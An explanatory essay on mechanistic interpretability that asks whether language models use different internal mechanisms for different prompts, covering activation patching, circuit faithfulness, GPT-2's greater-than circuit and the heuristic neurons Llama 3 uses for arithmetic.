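# Do language models use different mechanisms for different sums and different facts?

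## What it means for a mechanism to vary from prompt to prompt

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next piece of text. After "226 - 68 =" a competent model puts most of the probability on "158", and after "Miles Davis plays the" it puts most on "trumpet". Training produced this ability by adjusting billions of numbers until the model predicted text well. Nobody wrote a subtraction procedure or a table of musicians into the model, so researchers have to work out afterwards how it produces "158". Mechanistic interpretability is the field that attempts this by examining and altering the numbers inside a trained network.

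Researchers usually pick a task, such as subtraction or naming capitals, collect a few hundred prompts and describe how the model does the task. This assumes that the model does it the same way on every prompt, which may be false. A person who subtracts 68 from 226 on paper borrows twice, but adds 7 to 31 without any written procedure. *Mechanism* here means the computation that turns a prompt into the model's answer, described as steps that an intervention could test. The mechanism varies from prompt to prompt if those steps differ, and that is harder to determine than which parts of the network are active.

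### From "226 - 68 =" to "158"

Nearly all current language models are transformers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the architecture in the form most interpretability work uses, which goes back to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). The model first splits the text into tokens. In Llama 3 8B, an openly available model from Meta, every whole number from 0 to 1,000 is a single token, so the prompt "226-68=" has four tokens, one for each number and symbol. The answer, "158", is also a single token, so the model has to produce all three digits at once.

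Each token then becomes a vector, a long list of numbers. This vector is the starting value of the *residual stream*, a running state that the model keeps for every token position and that each layer adds to. A layer has two blocks. The attention block consists of *attention heads*, the only parts of the model that move information between positions. A head computes a weight for the current position and each earlier one, and these weights depend on the prompt. It then multiplies the states at those positions by a matrix that is the same for every prompt, and adds the weighted sum of the results to the current state.

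The second block, the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), works on one position at a time. It contains thousands of *MLP neurons*. Each neuron matches the current state against a pattern in its input weights and so produces one number, its activation. The block then adds to the residual stream the sum

n₁v₁ + n₂v₂ + n₃v₃ + …

where n₁ is the activation of neuron 1 on this prompt and v₁ is that neuron's output vector, which stays the same for all prompts. A neuron can thus contribute only one direction, and the prompt settles how much of it. (*Component* means an attention head or a whole MLP block.)

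After the last layer, the model multiplies the state at the final position, the one for "=", by a decoding matrix. This gives every token in the vocabulary a score, its *logit*, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Because the final state is a sum, the logit of "158" is also a sum of contributions from individual heads and neurons, if we ignore a rescaling step.

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) followed this prompt through Llama 3 8B. The first MLP block adds features such as "greater than 100" to each number's vector. A few attention heads then copy the two operands and the operator to the position of "=". There, the MLP blocks in the second half of the network raise the logit of "158", partly through *heuristic neurons*. Each of these neurons fires for a simple numerical pattern, such as a result between 150 and 180, and supports answers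 that fit it.

### Reading and altering the inside of a model

The *logit lens* takes a vector from inside the model, such as the running state halfway through or the output vector of one neuron, and applies the final decoding step to it as if the model ended there. This gives every token a score. If a neuron's output vector gives high scores to the numbers from 150 to 180, the neuron probably pushes the answer into that range. But if a vector matters only because a later block uses it, its token scores may look like noise. And even if "158" can be read from a vector, the answer may not depend on that vector. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts these techniques for non-experts, likewise distinguishes the logit lens, which reads the internal state, from activation patching, which intervenes on it.

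*Activation patching* takes three runs of the model. The researcher runs "21 + 17 =" and stores the internal activations, then runs "226 - 68 =" and notes the probability of "158". The third run repeats "226 - 68 =", but the researcher overwrites one activation, such as the output of one MLP block at the last position, with the stored one. If "158" becomes less likely and "38" more likely, that block carries information that differs between the prompts and affects the answer. Repeating the patch for every component shows which ones affect the answer.

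The map depends heavily on the choice of the other prompt. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example "The Colosseum is in". Patching from "The Louvre is in" locates the parts that deal with the landmark, while patching from an Italian version of the sentence locates the parts that carry the language. To find what selects the *relation*, the kind of fact requested, one would use two prompts about the Colosseum, one for its city and the other for its country. Similarly, for sums, "226 + 68 =" differs from the original only in the operator, whereas "21 + 17 =" changes both the operator and the operands.

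The direction of the patch also matters. Putting activations from another run into the correct run shows which parts the answer needs, while putting activations from the correct run into the other run shows which parts are enough to restore the answer. The two directions can give different results. Suppose two heads can each deliver "68" to the last position. Disrupting either one alone doesn't change the answer, so a researcher who disrupts the parts one at a time will conclude that neither matters. Heimersheim and Nanda warn about this case because some heads do little until another head fails.

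*Ablation* removes a part's contribution by setting its activation to zero, to its average over a set of prompts, or to its value on another prompt, which is the same as patching. Zero is a somewhat arbitrary choice, since ordinary prompts may never produce it. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) explain in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that the other two methods delete only the information that varies across the prompts used and preserve what is constant. For example, if the average comes from subtractions alone, the ablated part still carries the information that the prompt is a subtraction, but averaging over prompts with all four operators removes that information too.

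### Circuits and circuit faithfulness

A *circuit* is a subset of a model's components or neurons, with their connections, that reproduces most of its behaviour on a set of prompts. To find one, researchers score every component or connection by patching, or by a faster approximation to it, and keep the highest scorers. They then ablate everything else and measure how much of the model's performance is left:

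circuit faithfulness = (score of the circuit − score of the empty circuit) / (score of the full model − score of the empty circuit)

The empty circuit is the model with every part ablated, and subtracting its score removes the credit a circuit would get for doing nothing. In an invented example, the score is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a wrong one. The full model scores 5.0, the empty circuit 1.0 and the circuit under test 4.4, so circuit faithfulness is (4.4 − 1.0) / (5.0 − 1.0) = 0.85. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) use this formula in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* and note that the result can fall below 0 or exceed 1. A circuit can outscore the full model if it leaves out parts that work against the right answer. With a score of 5.4, the circuit in the example would have a faithfulness of 1.1.

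High circuit faithfulness means that the selected parts are enough to closely reproduce the model's behavior under the kind of ablation used. It doesn't show what those parts compute, or whether they compute it the same way on every prompt.

### What an average over prompts can hide

The usual procedure averages over prompts twice, first during the search, when researchers compute how important each connection is on each prompt and rank the connections by their average importance. Rai and colleagues point out that this treats every prompt as an instance of the same computation. A connection with importance 1.0 on half the prompts and 0 on the other half gets the same average as one with importance 0.5 on every prompt. A connection that raises the model's score for the right answer on half the prompts and lowers it equally on the rest averages zero, so the search leaves it out. And if the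 model uses one mechanism on half the prompts and another on the rest, the search can return the parts of both as a single circuit that is faithful on all the prompts.

The second average comes at the scoring stage. A circuit that scores 1.0 on 80 prompts and 0.2 on the other 20 averages 0.84, even though it misses most of what the model does on a fifth of the prompts. The order of the arithmetic also matters. Suppose the full model scores 4 and 1 on two prompts, the circuit scores 2 and 1.5, and the empty circuit scores 0 on both. The circuit recovers 50% on one prompt and 150% on the other. Averaging these percentages gives 100%, although the circuit matches the model on neither prompt. Averaging the raw scores first and then dividing gives 70%. Miller and colleagues urge researchers to look at the worst case as well as the average, which seems like a minimum requirement.

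### Comparing the circuits of two groups

A more direct approach is to split the prompts in advance, for example into sums that need a carry and sums that do not, then find a circuit for each group and compare the circuits. The two common ways to compare them measure different things.

Structural overlap is the extent to which two circuits share parts. One measure of it is the *Jaccard index*, also called intersection over union, which is the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. Two circuits of 100 connections each, with 60 in common, have an index of 60 / 140, or about 0.43. A difference in size lowers the index even when one circuit contains the other. If a circuit of 50 connections lies wholly inside one of 200, the index is only 0.25. *Circuit Compositions* (2024) therefore also measures the share of the smaller circuit that lies within the larger,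 which in this case is 1. Both measures count all connections equally, although some matter far more than others. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) note in *Have Faith in Faithfulness* that the connection from the input to the first MLP block is often crucial.

A *transfer test* checks whether a circuit found on one group of prompts also works on another. The researcher takes the circuit found on sums with a carry, runs it on sums without a carry while ablating everything else, and computes circuit faithfulness there. The test assumes, as Hanna and colleagues state, that if the model uses the same mechanism for both groups, each circuit should be faithful on the other's prompts. The researcher should compare the transferred circuit's score with that of the circuit found on the no-carry sums, allowing for chance differences. If the no-carry circuit scores 0.90 and the transferred one 0.86,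 the difference might disappear with another sample of test prompts.

Unlike the Jaccard index, a transfer test can give different results depending on which circuit is tested on the other's prompts. A large circuit that contains a small one may do well on the small one's prompts, while the small one fails on the large one's. Rai and colleagues take a one-way failure as a sign either that one mechanism includes the other or that two distinct mechanisms partly overlap. They regard failure in both directions as stronger evidence of different mechanisms. It is stronger, but it is still evidence about the circuits' parts, and concluding that the mechanisms differ requires a further argument.

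### Three readings of a difference

Suppose the comparison shows that sums with results near 160 depend on one set of neurons and sums with results near 40 depend on a mostly different set. There are at least three ways to understand this.

The model may have one rule spread over many neurons, as in a lookup table. In a printed multiplication table, 7 × 8 and 3 × 4 are in different cells, but the same procedure of finding the row and column and reading the entry works for both. If neurons are like these cells, ablating the ones for results near 160 will ruin sums around 160 and spare the rest, and the transfer test can fail in both directions, even though the rule is the same throughout. Selective damage alone therefore cannot establish that there are several rules. A single short description would favour the lookup table if it predicted, for sums nobody has yet examined, which neurons will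 fire, how strongly, and what answer the model will give after a particular patch. For instance, if the neurons differ only in where their ranges begin, one formula covers them all.

Alternatively, the model may apply different rules to different inputs, so that both the steps and the intermediate quantities differ. It might answer "31 + 7 =" by keeping the tens digit and adding the units, and "226 - 68 =" by estimating the size of the result and working out its last digit separately. It would be strong evidence of different rules if altering one intermediate quantity, such as the estimated size, changed the answers in one group of prompts but not in the other, and altering some other quantity changed the answers in that other group. A formula that fits one group closely but fails at a recognisable boundary, such as the first sum that needs a carry, would also be evidence of different rules.

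The line between these two is not sharp, since a table whose entries have nothing in common could equally be described as many tiny rules. The most useful test seems to be how much the description has to grow to cover new kinds of prompt. It is still one rule if changing a number or two is enough, but a list of several rules if every new kind needs its own clause.

The remaining possibility is that the difference comes from the measuring method. Miller and colleagues give an example with a tiny transformer that computes what share of the characters so far are "x". Its makers compiled it from a known program, so its mechanism is known. One connection in it supplies only the positions of the characters, which are the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys this information, so the circuit has to include the connection. Patching from another input leaves the information intact, so the circuit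 can do without the connection. The two methods therefore give different circuits for the same model and prompts. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) argue in *All Circuits Lead to Rome* that even a fixed method doesn't guarantee a unique result, because one task in one model can have several faithful circuits that share few connections.

This last reading calls for a control that repeats the search on the same group of prompts, with a fresh sample, another kind of ablation or a different second prompt for patching. If the circuits from these repeats differ from each other as much as the two groups' circuits do, the comparison between the groups is no evidence that the model processes them differently.

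## Tracing the greater-than circuit in GPT-2 across start years and sentence types

Comparing two numbers follows one simple rule, so it is a good task in which to look for a rule spread over many neurons. GPT-2 small, a 124-million-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2019, can compare years in some sentences. After "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", it gives most of the probability to two-digit endings above 32. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, traced this ability to a circuit. This is an early study of a small model, but they examined single neurons and tested the same circuit on other kinds of sentence, so their results help show whether the mechanism changes with the numbers or the wording.

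### The task and its two measures

All the main prompts use the war sentence as a template. The noun is one of 120 things that can have a duration, such as a dynasty or a pilgrimage, and the last two digits of the first year (the *start year* below) run from 02 to 98. GPT-2 splits most such years into two tokens, like "17" and "32", so the next token it predicts is the two-digit end year. The researchers left out years that GPT-2 reads as one token, such as 1700, because the token "00" never follows the token "17" in ordinary text.

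They scored the model in two ways:

probability difference = total probability of years above the start year − total probability of years up to and including it

cutoff sharpness = probability of the year just after the start year − probability of the year just before it

A model that always answered 99 would score 100% on the first measure, so the second is needed to check that the answer depends on the start year. On 10,000 prompts, GPT-2 averaged a probability difference of 81.7% and a cutoff sharpness of 6.0%, with standard deviations of 19.3% and 7.2%, so it did noticeably better on some prompts than on others. Its probabilities also fall again 15 to 20 years after the start year, probably because its answers reflect how long wars and dynasties usually lasted in its training text as well as the greater-than rule.

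### Path patching with the 01-dataset

Ordinary activation patching replaces a component's output for every later part of the model. If patching MLP 10 makes the answer worse, MLP 10 may affect the answer directly or through MLP 11, which receives its output. *Path patching* makes the replacement along only one route. To measure the direct effect of MLP 10, the researchers give the final decoding step the output that MLP 10 would produce on a second prompt, while layer 11 still receives the normal output. To measure what an attention head contributes through MLP 10, they change only the head's contribution to MLP 10's input, recompute MLP 10, and pass the result on.

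The second prompt is the same sentence with the start year changed to 01, as in "The war lasted from the year 1701 to the year 17". Hanna and colleagues call these prompts the 01-dataset. A component that normally raises the probability of years above 32 will instead raise the probability of years above 01, many of which are wrong, so the probability difference drops.

The researchers searched backwards from the answer. They first tested the direct effect of each of GPT-2's 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks, then looked for components that act through MLP 11, and then for those that act through MLPs 10, 9 and 8. For each component, they recorded the change in probability difference over 490 prompts.

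### Heads copy the start year and MLPs compare

The resulting circuit contains seven attention heads in layers 5 to 9 and the MLP blocks of layers 8 to 11, the last four of the model. The heads attend from the end of the sentence to the start year. When the logit lens decodes a head's output on a prompt with start year 32, the highest-scoring token in the vocabulary is "32". So the heads appear to copy the number, and the comparison happens later.

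The outputs of MLPs 9 and 10 raise the model's scores for years above the start year. MLP 11 raises the scores of roughly the first fifty of those years, which would be consistent with a limit on how long an event lasts. MLP 8 affects the answer mostly through the other three MLPs. Patching its direct route lowers performance by 14%, while patching its routes through later MLPs lowers it by 39%. MLP 10 affects the answer mostly directly, with drops of 56% for the direct route and 16% through later MLPs.

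To test the circuit as a whole, the researchers gave the real start year only to the connections in the circuit and the 01 prompt to everything else. The probability difference was 72.7%, about 89% of the full model's, and the cutoff was slightly sharper than before, at 8%. When they did the reverse, with the 01 prompt inside the circuit and the real one outside it, the probability difference fell to −36.6%, so the model now gave invalid years more probability than valid ones. That is about what one would expect if the circuit is the main route for the start year, because the model would then behave as if the war began in 1701.

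Even the copying step varies a little with the number. The heads attend to some start years more strongly than others, and only weakly to 01. Using the 01 values for the parts of the heads that determine where they attend reduced the circuit's performance by 15%, while using them for the content the heads copy destroyed it.

### Why the comparison takes many neurons

Hanna and colleagues patched the direct contribution of each of the 3,072 neurons in MLP 10 and found that most made almost no difference. They then examined the neurons that mattered most and found that none of them computes greater-than on its own.

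A single neuron cannot place the cutoff for every start year because its output vector is fixed. If a(s) is the neuron's activation for start year s, and w(y) is the score its output vector gives to candidate year y, then the neuron adds a(s) × w(y) to the score of y. A new start year rescales the whole pattern w, but greater-than needs a different pattern, with the cutoff after 20 for one prompt and after 60 for another. The fourth most important neuron in MLP 10 cannot place the cutoff, but it still helps because it always raises the scores of later years, which are more likely to be correct whatever the start year.

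A sum of neurons can. Take an invented set in which neuron N_t is active when the start year is at least t, and lowers every candidate up to and including t by one point. With t = 20, 40 and 60, the scores are:

| Start year | Active neurons | 10 | 30 | 50 | 70 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | N_20 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 40 | N_20, N_40 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 60 | N_20, N_40, N_60 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

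In every row, candidates after the start year keep their score of 0 and earlier ones fall below it. A different set of neurons is active for each start year, but one rule describes all of them. Three neurons only approximate the rule. For start year 55, only N_20 and N_40 are active, so 50 wrongly keeps its score of 0. With one neuron for every year, the cutoff is exact. A candidate y no later than the start year s then loses s − y + 1 points, one for each value of t from y to s, and later candidates lose nothing.

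Comparing circuits could easily make this look like several mechanisms. If we count every active neuron, the circuit for start year 20 is N_20 alone and the circuit for 60 contains all three neurons, so their Jaccard index is 1/3. If we run the small circuit on start year 60, it lowers 10 but not 30 or 50. The large circuit works on start year 20. The transfer test fails in only one direction because a later start year activates more neurons of the same kind.

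GPT-2's own neurons are less regular. The third most important one contributes nothing for start years from about 10 to 50 and has a distinct pattern for the rest. The tenth lowers the scores of all candidates when the start year is among the last ten or so, where few valid answers remain. The summed contributions of the top ten neurons give an imperfect greater-than, and those of the top 100 or 200 show a consistent step between the start year and the year after it. Heuristic neurons in arithmetic work in much the same way. The sum clearly depends on different neurons for different start years. But the researchers did not look for a formula that would predict one neuron's pattern from another's, as the formula for N_t does, so these measurements fit either one regular rule or a looser collection of tendencies that together produce the right pattern.

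The logit lens ignores a rescaling step before the final scores, which could have distorted these patterns. To check, the researchers patched the same neurons' direct routes with the 01-dataset and compared the model's actual output scores before and after. The patterns were essentially the same, differing only in magnitude.

### The same circuit in other sentences

Changing the wording gave more varied results. Hanna and colleagues first took three prompt types on which GPT-2 also prefers larger numbers, and ablated everything outside the year circuit:

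- "The war started in the year 1732 and ended in the year 17" kept 98.8% of the model's performance.
- A sentence giving the price range of a luxury good, such as a watch, kept 88.9%.
- A rising list, "1599, 1607, 1633, 1679, 1732, 17", kept 67.8%.

For the rising list, GPT-2 used the entire year circuit plus MLP 7 and two extra heads. Adding these brought recovery to 90.3%. The extra heads feed MLP 7, which feeds MLP 8, so they come before the blocks that make later years more likely. GPT-2 probably does some extra processing on the list and then makes the same comparison, though the recovery figures alone cannot establish this.

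Three other number tasks relied on an entirely different set of heads and MLPs. Given the falling list "1799, 1753, 1733, 1701, 1632, 16", GPT-2 put about equal probability on numbers above and below 32. In "1695, 1697, 1699, 1701, 1703, 17", the exact answer is 05, but the model often gave the start year plus one. After "1732 is smaller than 17", it always repeated 32, although the greater-than circuit could have produced a correct answer. This difference in components is the study's best evidence that GPT-2 uses different mechanisms for similar-looking number prompts. What those mechanisms compute is unclear, because the model fails on all three tasks and may simply be copying on the last one.

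The circuit also operates where it should not. The answer should be smaller than 32 after both "The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17" and "The war lasted from the year 732 BC to the year 7". GPT-2 predicts larger numbers in both cases, the year circuit alone recovers more than 90% of that behaviour, and patching its parts improves the answers. Lists of random years activate it too. GPT-2 mostly continues short lists with a number larger than the last one, but this preference fades as the lists get longer, and at twenty numbers about half the continuations are smaller.

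At least in a model as small as GPT-2, which parts of the model respond depends more on a sentence's wording than on the operation it calls for. GPT-2 uses the greater-than circuit for "ended … started" sentences, which call for less-than, but uses other components for "is smaller than" sentences, which call for greater-than.

### Memorisation or arithmetic

Hanna and colleagues argue that GPT-2's mechanism is somewhere between a general ability to order numbers and a memorised list, for each start year, of the years that usually come after it.

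To look for evidence of the general ability, they first compared GPT-2's internal vectors for different start years. They used principal component analysis, which projects vectors onto the directions in which they vary most. On a two-dimensional plot, the inputs to MLP 8 lie along a curve in the order of the years. The outputs of the relevant heads show the same order, but those of an irrelevant head do not. Most of the order is already present in GPT-2's initial vectors for the year tokens, although 02 to 09 form a separate group.

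The interventions gave little sign that GPT-2 depends on an ordered representation, although one would be a convenient input for a comparison. Removing the directions found by the analysis hardly changed performance. The researchers also used LEACE to delete from the heads' outputs all the information a linear classifier could use to recover the start year. The probability difference fell substantially, from 81.7% to 64.7%, but most of the ability remained. GPT-2 also failed at less-than and at giving exact answers, which is further evidence against general arithmetic.

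However, a model that had memorised particular sentences would probably not use the same parts for wars, watches and lists. The researchers suggest that the heads may deliver the start year to a kind of lookup table in the MLPs, which raises the probability of the years that GPT-2 has learned come later. Finding the number, recognising (imperfectly) that the situation calls for the table and retrieving the right entries involves more than recalling a sentence. This seems a fair description of the evidence, but a lookup table can still carry out one rule, as the N_t neurons do. It would help to know how regular the entries are.

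### A sparser description of MLP 10

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, came closer to answering that. A *transcoder* is a substitute for an MLP block. It has many more units than the block, called features, and is trained to match the block's output with only a few features active at a time. The researchers trained one for MLP 10 and ran it on 100 prompts of the form "The war lasted from 1732 to 17", one for each start year from 1700 to 1799.

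They confirmed the importance of MLP 10 and of head 1 in layer 9, which also belongs to the original circuit. The three features whose activation varied most across the prompts each respond to start years in a certain range and promote the years that follow. The N_t example is similar, except that N_t suppresses earlier years. A handful of features recovered most of the model's performance, while reaching the same level took many more neurons. The untidy neurons of MLP 10 may therefore be working together to apply a fairly regular set of rules about ranges of years.

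This evidence calls for caution because the transcoder is an approximation and did not recover the model's full performance. Its 24th feature raised all years about equally and made the results sharply worse. The method also favours features that respond differently to different start years, because training rewards sparse activity and the researchers selected the features that varied most from one start year to the next. A feature that did the same thing for every start year would have ranked low. Dunefsky and colleagues say only that the computation may approximately happen this way.

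### Other circuits and larger models

Later searches did not always find the same heads. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) describes a circuit with different heads. When both circuits keep all MLP blocks, this one reaches a probability difference of 0.761, compared with 0.768 for the original heads. The circuit in *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) includes late heads that may not help with the task. The model and the kind of prompt were the same each time, so these differences come from the searches.

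Larger models do not necessarily use the same mechanism as GPT-2 either. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, tested Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B, which each use about a billion parameters per token. OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model, has 7 billion in total. All three gave a valid end year as their top answer on 99.6% of prompts. In each model, Xu selected the five heads that attend most selectively from the end of the sentence to the start year and replaced their outputs with averages. Accuracy fell by 68.6 percentage points in Pythia, 0.6 in OLMo and 4.6 in OLMoE. Doing the same to random heads in the same layers had almost no effect.

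The OLMo result is weak evidence that the heads don't matter, because a model can answer accurately here without using the start year. The start years went no higher than 88, so an answer such as 95 is always right. Xu also measured the average score of valid years minus that of invalid ones, and in OLMo this margin shrank from 5.0 to about 3.0. In OLMoE, ablating eight heads that normally attend to the previous token reduced accuracy by 6.0 points, slightly more than the 4.6 points from ablating the five selected heads.

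This single-author preprint tests only attention heads, so it leaves open whether the MLPs of these models compare years as GPT-2's seem to. Other heads may also carry the start year in OLMo. Still, the results make it risky to assume that language models in general use the GPT-2 circuit to compute greater-than. Because the differences are between models, they don't show how much any one model changes its method from prompt to prompt.

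### What an average over start years leaves out

Hanna and colleagues chose the parts of their circuit by average effect, which can hide differences between start years, as the N_t example shows. If we switch off N_40, nothing changes for start year 20, because the neuron was already inactive. For 40, the candidate 30 rises to 0 and is wrongly accepted. For 60, the other two neurons still keep every early candidate below 0. The average of one wrongly accepted candidate in three prompts doesn't show that the neuron is needed only for start year 40.

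The 01-dataset probably also biases the average toward late start years. Changing the start year from 05 to 01 makes only four wrong years look valid (02 to 05), while changing it from 90 to 01 makes 89 look valid. Patching can therefore hurt performance far more on prompts with late start years, and the components that matter there will tend to rank higher. Repeating the search with a second prompt whose start year is a fixed number of years earlier, and reporting each component's effect by start year, would show how much the choice of 01 shaped the circuit.

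Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patching*, don't use a second prompt. They rank components by gradients, which measure how the model's error on the task would respond to small changes in its weights, and average these over paraphrases of each prompt. This removes the dependence on 01, but it also averages out differences between wordings, so the method is poorly suited to testing whether wording changes the mechanism.

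Finding a separate circuit for each prompt does not solve the problem if the circuits consist of connections between heads and whole MLP blocks. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, found such circuits for greater-than and two other tasks in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, and report that circuits within one template are very similar in most cases. This suggests that changing the start year usually leaves the main connections in place. But N_20, N_40 and N_60 would all be inside one MLP block, so the circuits for start years 20 and 60 would look identical.

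Wu and colleagues found that circuits differed clearly across templates, in one case forming two groups with almost no overlap. This finding comes from their other tasks, because their greater-than data has only one template. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) likewise reports that GPT-2 small's circuits for identifying who received an object in a sentence split into two clusters, depending on the order of the names.

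A search over mixed prompts could miss such a split. Rai and colleagues found a circuit that was faithful to two tasks when they searched on an equal mixture of both, but a circuit found on either task alone was not faithful to both. Hanna, Liu and Variengien avoided this problem by finding the circuit on one template and testing it on others. But their recovery figures are averages over start years, and an average of 98.8% could include a few years on which the circuit does badly.

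## Recording and ablating single neurons during arithmetic

GPT-2 small can often recognize that one year is later than another, but it fails on prompts that require an exact number, so research on sums uses larger models. An early study, *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models using Causal Mediation Analysis* (Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan, 2023), found the components that matter for arithmetic and traced how information moves between them, but did not explain how the MLP blocks turn two operands into a result. Nikankin and colleagues investigated this by recording and ablating individual neurons, and concluded that the models rely on a "bag of heuristics" instead of an algorithm.

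### Narrowing the circuit to 200 neurons per layer

Nikankin and colleagues studied Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B and two older open models, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, with no extra training on arithmetic. Most of their prompts have two operands from 0 to 300, one of the four basic operators and an equals sign. The answer must be a single token, which rules out negative results and, in Pythia and GPT-J, results above about 520. Division drops the remainder, so "45 ÷ 4 =" should give 11. Stolfo and colleagues had put solved examples before each sum, but Nikankin and colleagues left them out because the circuit might otherwise include parts that only process the examples. They also searched for the circuit using only sums that the model gets right.

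To find the circuit, the researchers patched in activations from a random second prompt, such as "21 + 17 =", and scored each component by

effect = ½ × [(P′(other) − P(other)) / P(other) + (P(right) − P′(right)) / P′(right)]

Here "right" is the answer to the original prompt, "other" is the answer to the second prompt, and P and P′ are the probabilities before and after the patch. Because the changes are relative, tiny probabilities can dominate the score. If the other answer rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, the first fraction is 99, although the model still almost never gives that answer. The researchers repeated the measurement with logits and the same components had the highest scores, so using relative changes probably did not distort the circuit much.

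Very few attention heads matter for arithmetic in Llama 3 8B. Three are used for all four operators, one for each operand and one for the operator. Addition, subtraction and division each need only six heads, while multiplication needs twenty to reach a circuit faithfulness of 0.90, so the operators differ a little even before the MLP blocks calculate anything. The whole circuit has an average faithfulness of 0.96.

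The researchers then trained linear classifiers to read the answer from the model's running state. These worked well only at the final position and only from layer 16 of 32 onwards, which suggests that the MLP blocks in the second half of the model write the answer. Patching the neurons of these blocks one at a time showed that most have almost no effect. Faithfulness stayed high when the researchers kept only the 200 most important neurons in each of these layers (roughly 1.5% of the total, or 3,200 neurons for each operator) and set the others to their averages.

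### How much the operators share

Nikankin and colleagues report that roughly 45% of the important neurons for each operator are unique, and therefore treat each operator's neurons as a separate circuit. The 45% appears to come from the average Jaccard index between two operators' sets, which is 54%. Two sets of 3,200 neurons with that index share about 2,240, or 70% of each set. So only about 30% of one operator's neurons are missing from another's, and the fraction that none of the other three operators uses must be smaller still. Two sets of 200 neurons picked at random from a layer of 14,336 would share about three.

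Other ways of selecting neurons give quite different results. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, ranked the neurons of Llama 3 8B by how well their activations distinguish calculations on a single digit, such as 7 + 1 in the units place. The top 100 neurons for addition and the top 100 for subtraction overlapped by 19% for the units, 9.2% for the tens and 19.8% for the hundreds. A neuron that distinguishes 7 + 1 from 7 + 2 may not distinguish 7 − 1 from 7 − 2, so this ranking may favour operator-specific neurons. Patching favours neurons with a large effect on the answer, which could include some that make a range of results more likely, whatever the operator.

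In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) searched for groups of neurons without first choosing a task. They ran Llama 3.1 8B on ten million prompts, mostly from web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical text, and grouped neurons that influenced the same predictions unusually often. One group, with eight neurons in layers 18 and 19, supports addition. Another, with 42 neurons in layers 18 to 21, supports both multiplication and division. It is active on "2*8=", on the factorisation of 799 into 17 and 47, and when the model converts 112 kilometres into 68 miles (the exact figure is nearly 70). Multiplication and division therefore seem to use one mechanism, or at least share a large part of one. The separation from addition is less informative, because at each setting the method allows each neuron in only one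 group.

Some neurons matter more for one operator than for another, but the evidence doesn't support a separate circuit for each of the four operators. Counting shared neurons can't show whether a shared neuron has different effects under different operators.

### Sorting neurons by the sums that activate them

To find out what the important neurons do, Nikankin and colleagues plotted each neuron's activation on a grid, with the first operand on one axis and the second on the other. Many of the grids show a clear pattern. For example, the grid for neuron 12,439 in layer 24, which responds to subtractions with results between 150 and 180, shows a diagonal band.

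The researchers then automated the sorting. For the layer-24 neuron and the heuristic "result from 150 to 180", the procedure works like this:

1. Record the neuron's activation on every subtraction with operands up to 300 and a result of at least 0. There are 45,451 of these.
2. Apply the logit lens to the neuron's output vector, and enter in each cell of a second grid the score of that cell's correct result. The cell for 226 and 68 gets the score of "158".
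3. Multiply the two grids cell by cell. The product estimates how much the neuron supports the right answer to each subtraction.
4. List the 4,216 subtractions with results from 150 to 180, and the 4,216 with the highest values in the product grid. If the lists share at least 60% of their entries, the neuron counts as an example of this heuristic.

The test runs separately for every operator and for every heuristic on a list that the researchers drew up by looking at activation grids. A neuron can pass for several heuristics. The list has five types:

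| Type | The neuron responds when … | Example in Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Range | an operand or the result lies in an interval | subtractions with results from 150 to 180 |
| Modulo | an operand or the result leaves a given remainder | multiplications involving multiples of 13 |
| Pattern | an operand or the result has certain digits | additions with a 6 in the tens place of the result |
| Identical operands | the two operands are equal | subtractions of a number from itself, where the neuron promotes "0" |
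| Multi-result | the result is one of a few unrelated numbers (division only) | divisions that give 1, 2, 7 or 8 |

Nikankin and colleagues also distinguish direct from indirect heuristics. A *direct heuristic* neuron responds to a pattern in both operands and raises the scores of matching results. An *indirect heuristic* neuron responds to one operand, and its output vector often carries information for later blocks instead of an answer. For example, one neuron in layer 16 responds to additions with small operands, but the highest-scoring numbers in its output vector include 922, 169 and 322, which have no obvious connection to small sums. For indirect heuristics, the procedure skips steps 2 and 3 and uses only the activations. Across both types, the procedure classified 91% of the 3,200 neurons for each operator.

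### How many weak preferences produce "158"

By the time the later neurons act on "226 - 68 =", the last position already holds features of both operands, such as the fact that 68 ends in 8. An invented example with only four of these neurons shows how their effects can combine. Each neuron adds one point to every candidate that fits its pattern:

| Pattern | 148 | 153 | 156 | 158 | 168 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
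| Result from 150 to 180 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Tens digit 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Even result | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Remainder 3 when divided by 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |

The number 158 is the only one from 0 to 999 that gets all four points, although none of these neurons identifies it alone. If the points are logits, softmax makes 158 about 2.7 times as probable as any number with three points. In the real model, hundreds of neurons contribute unequally, and some may support wrong answers.

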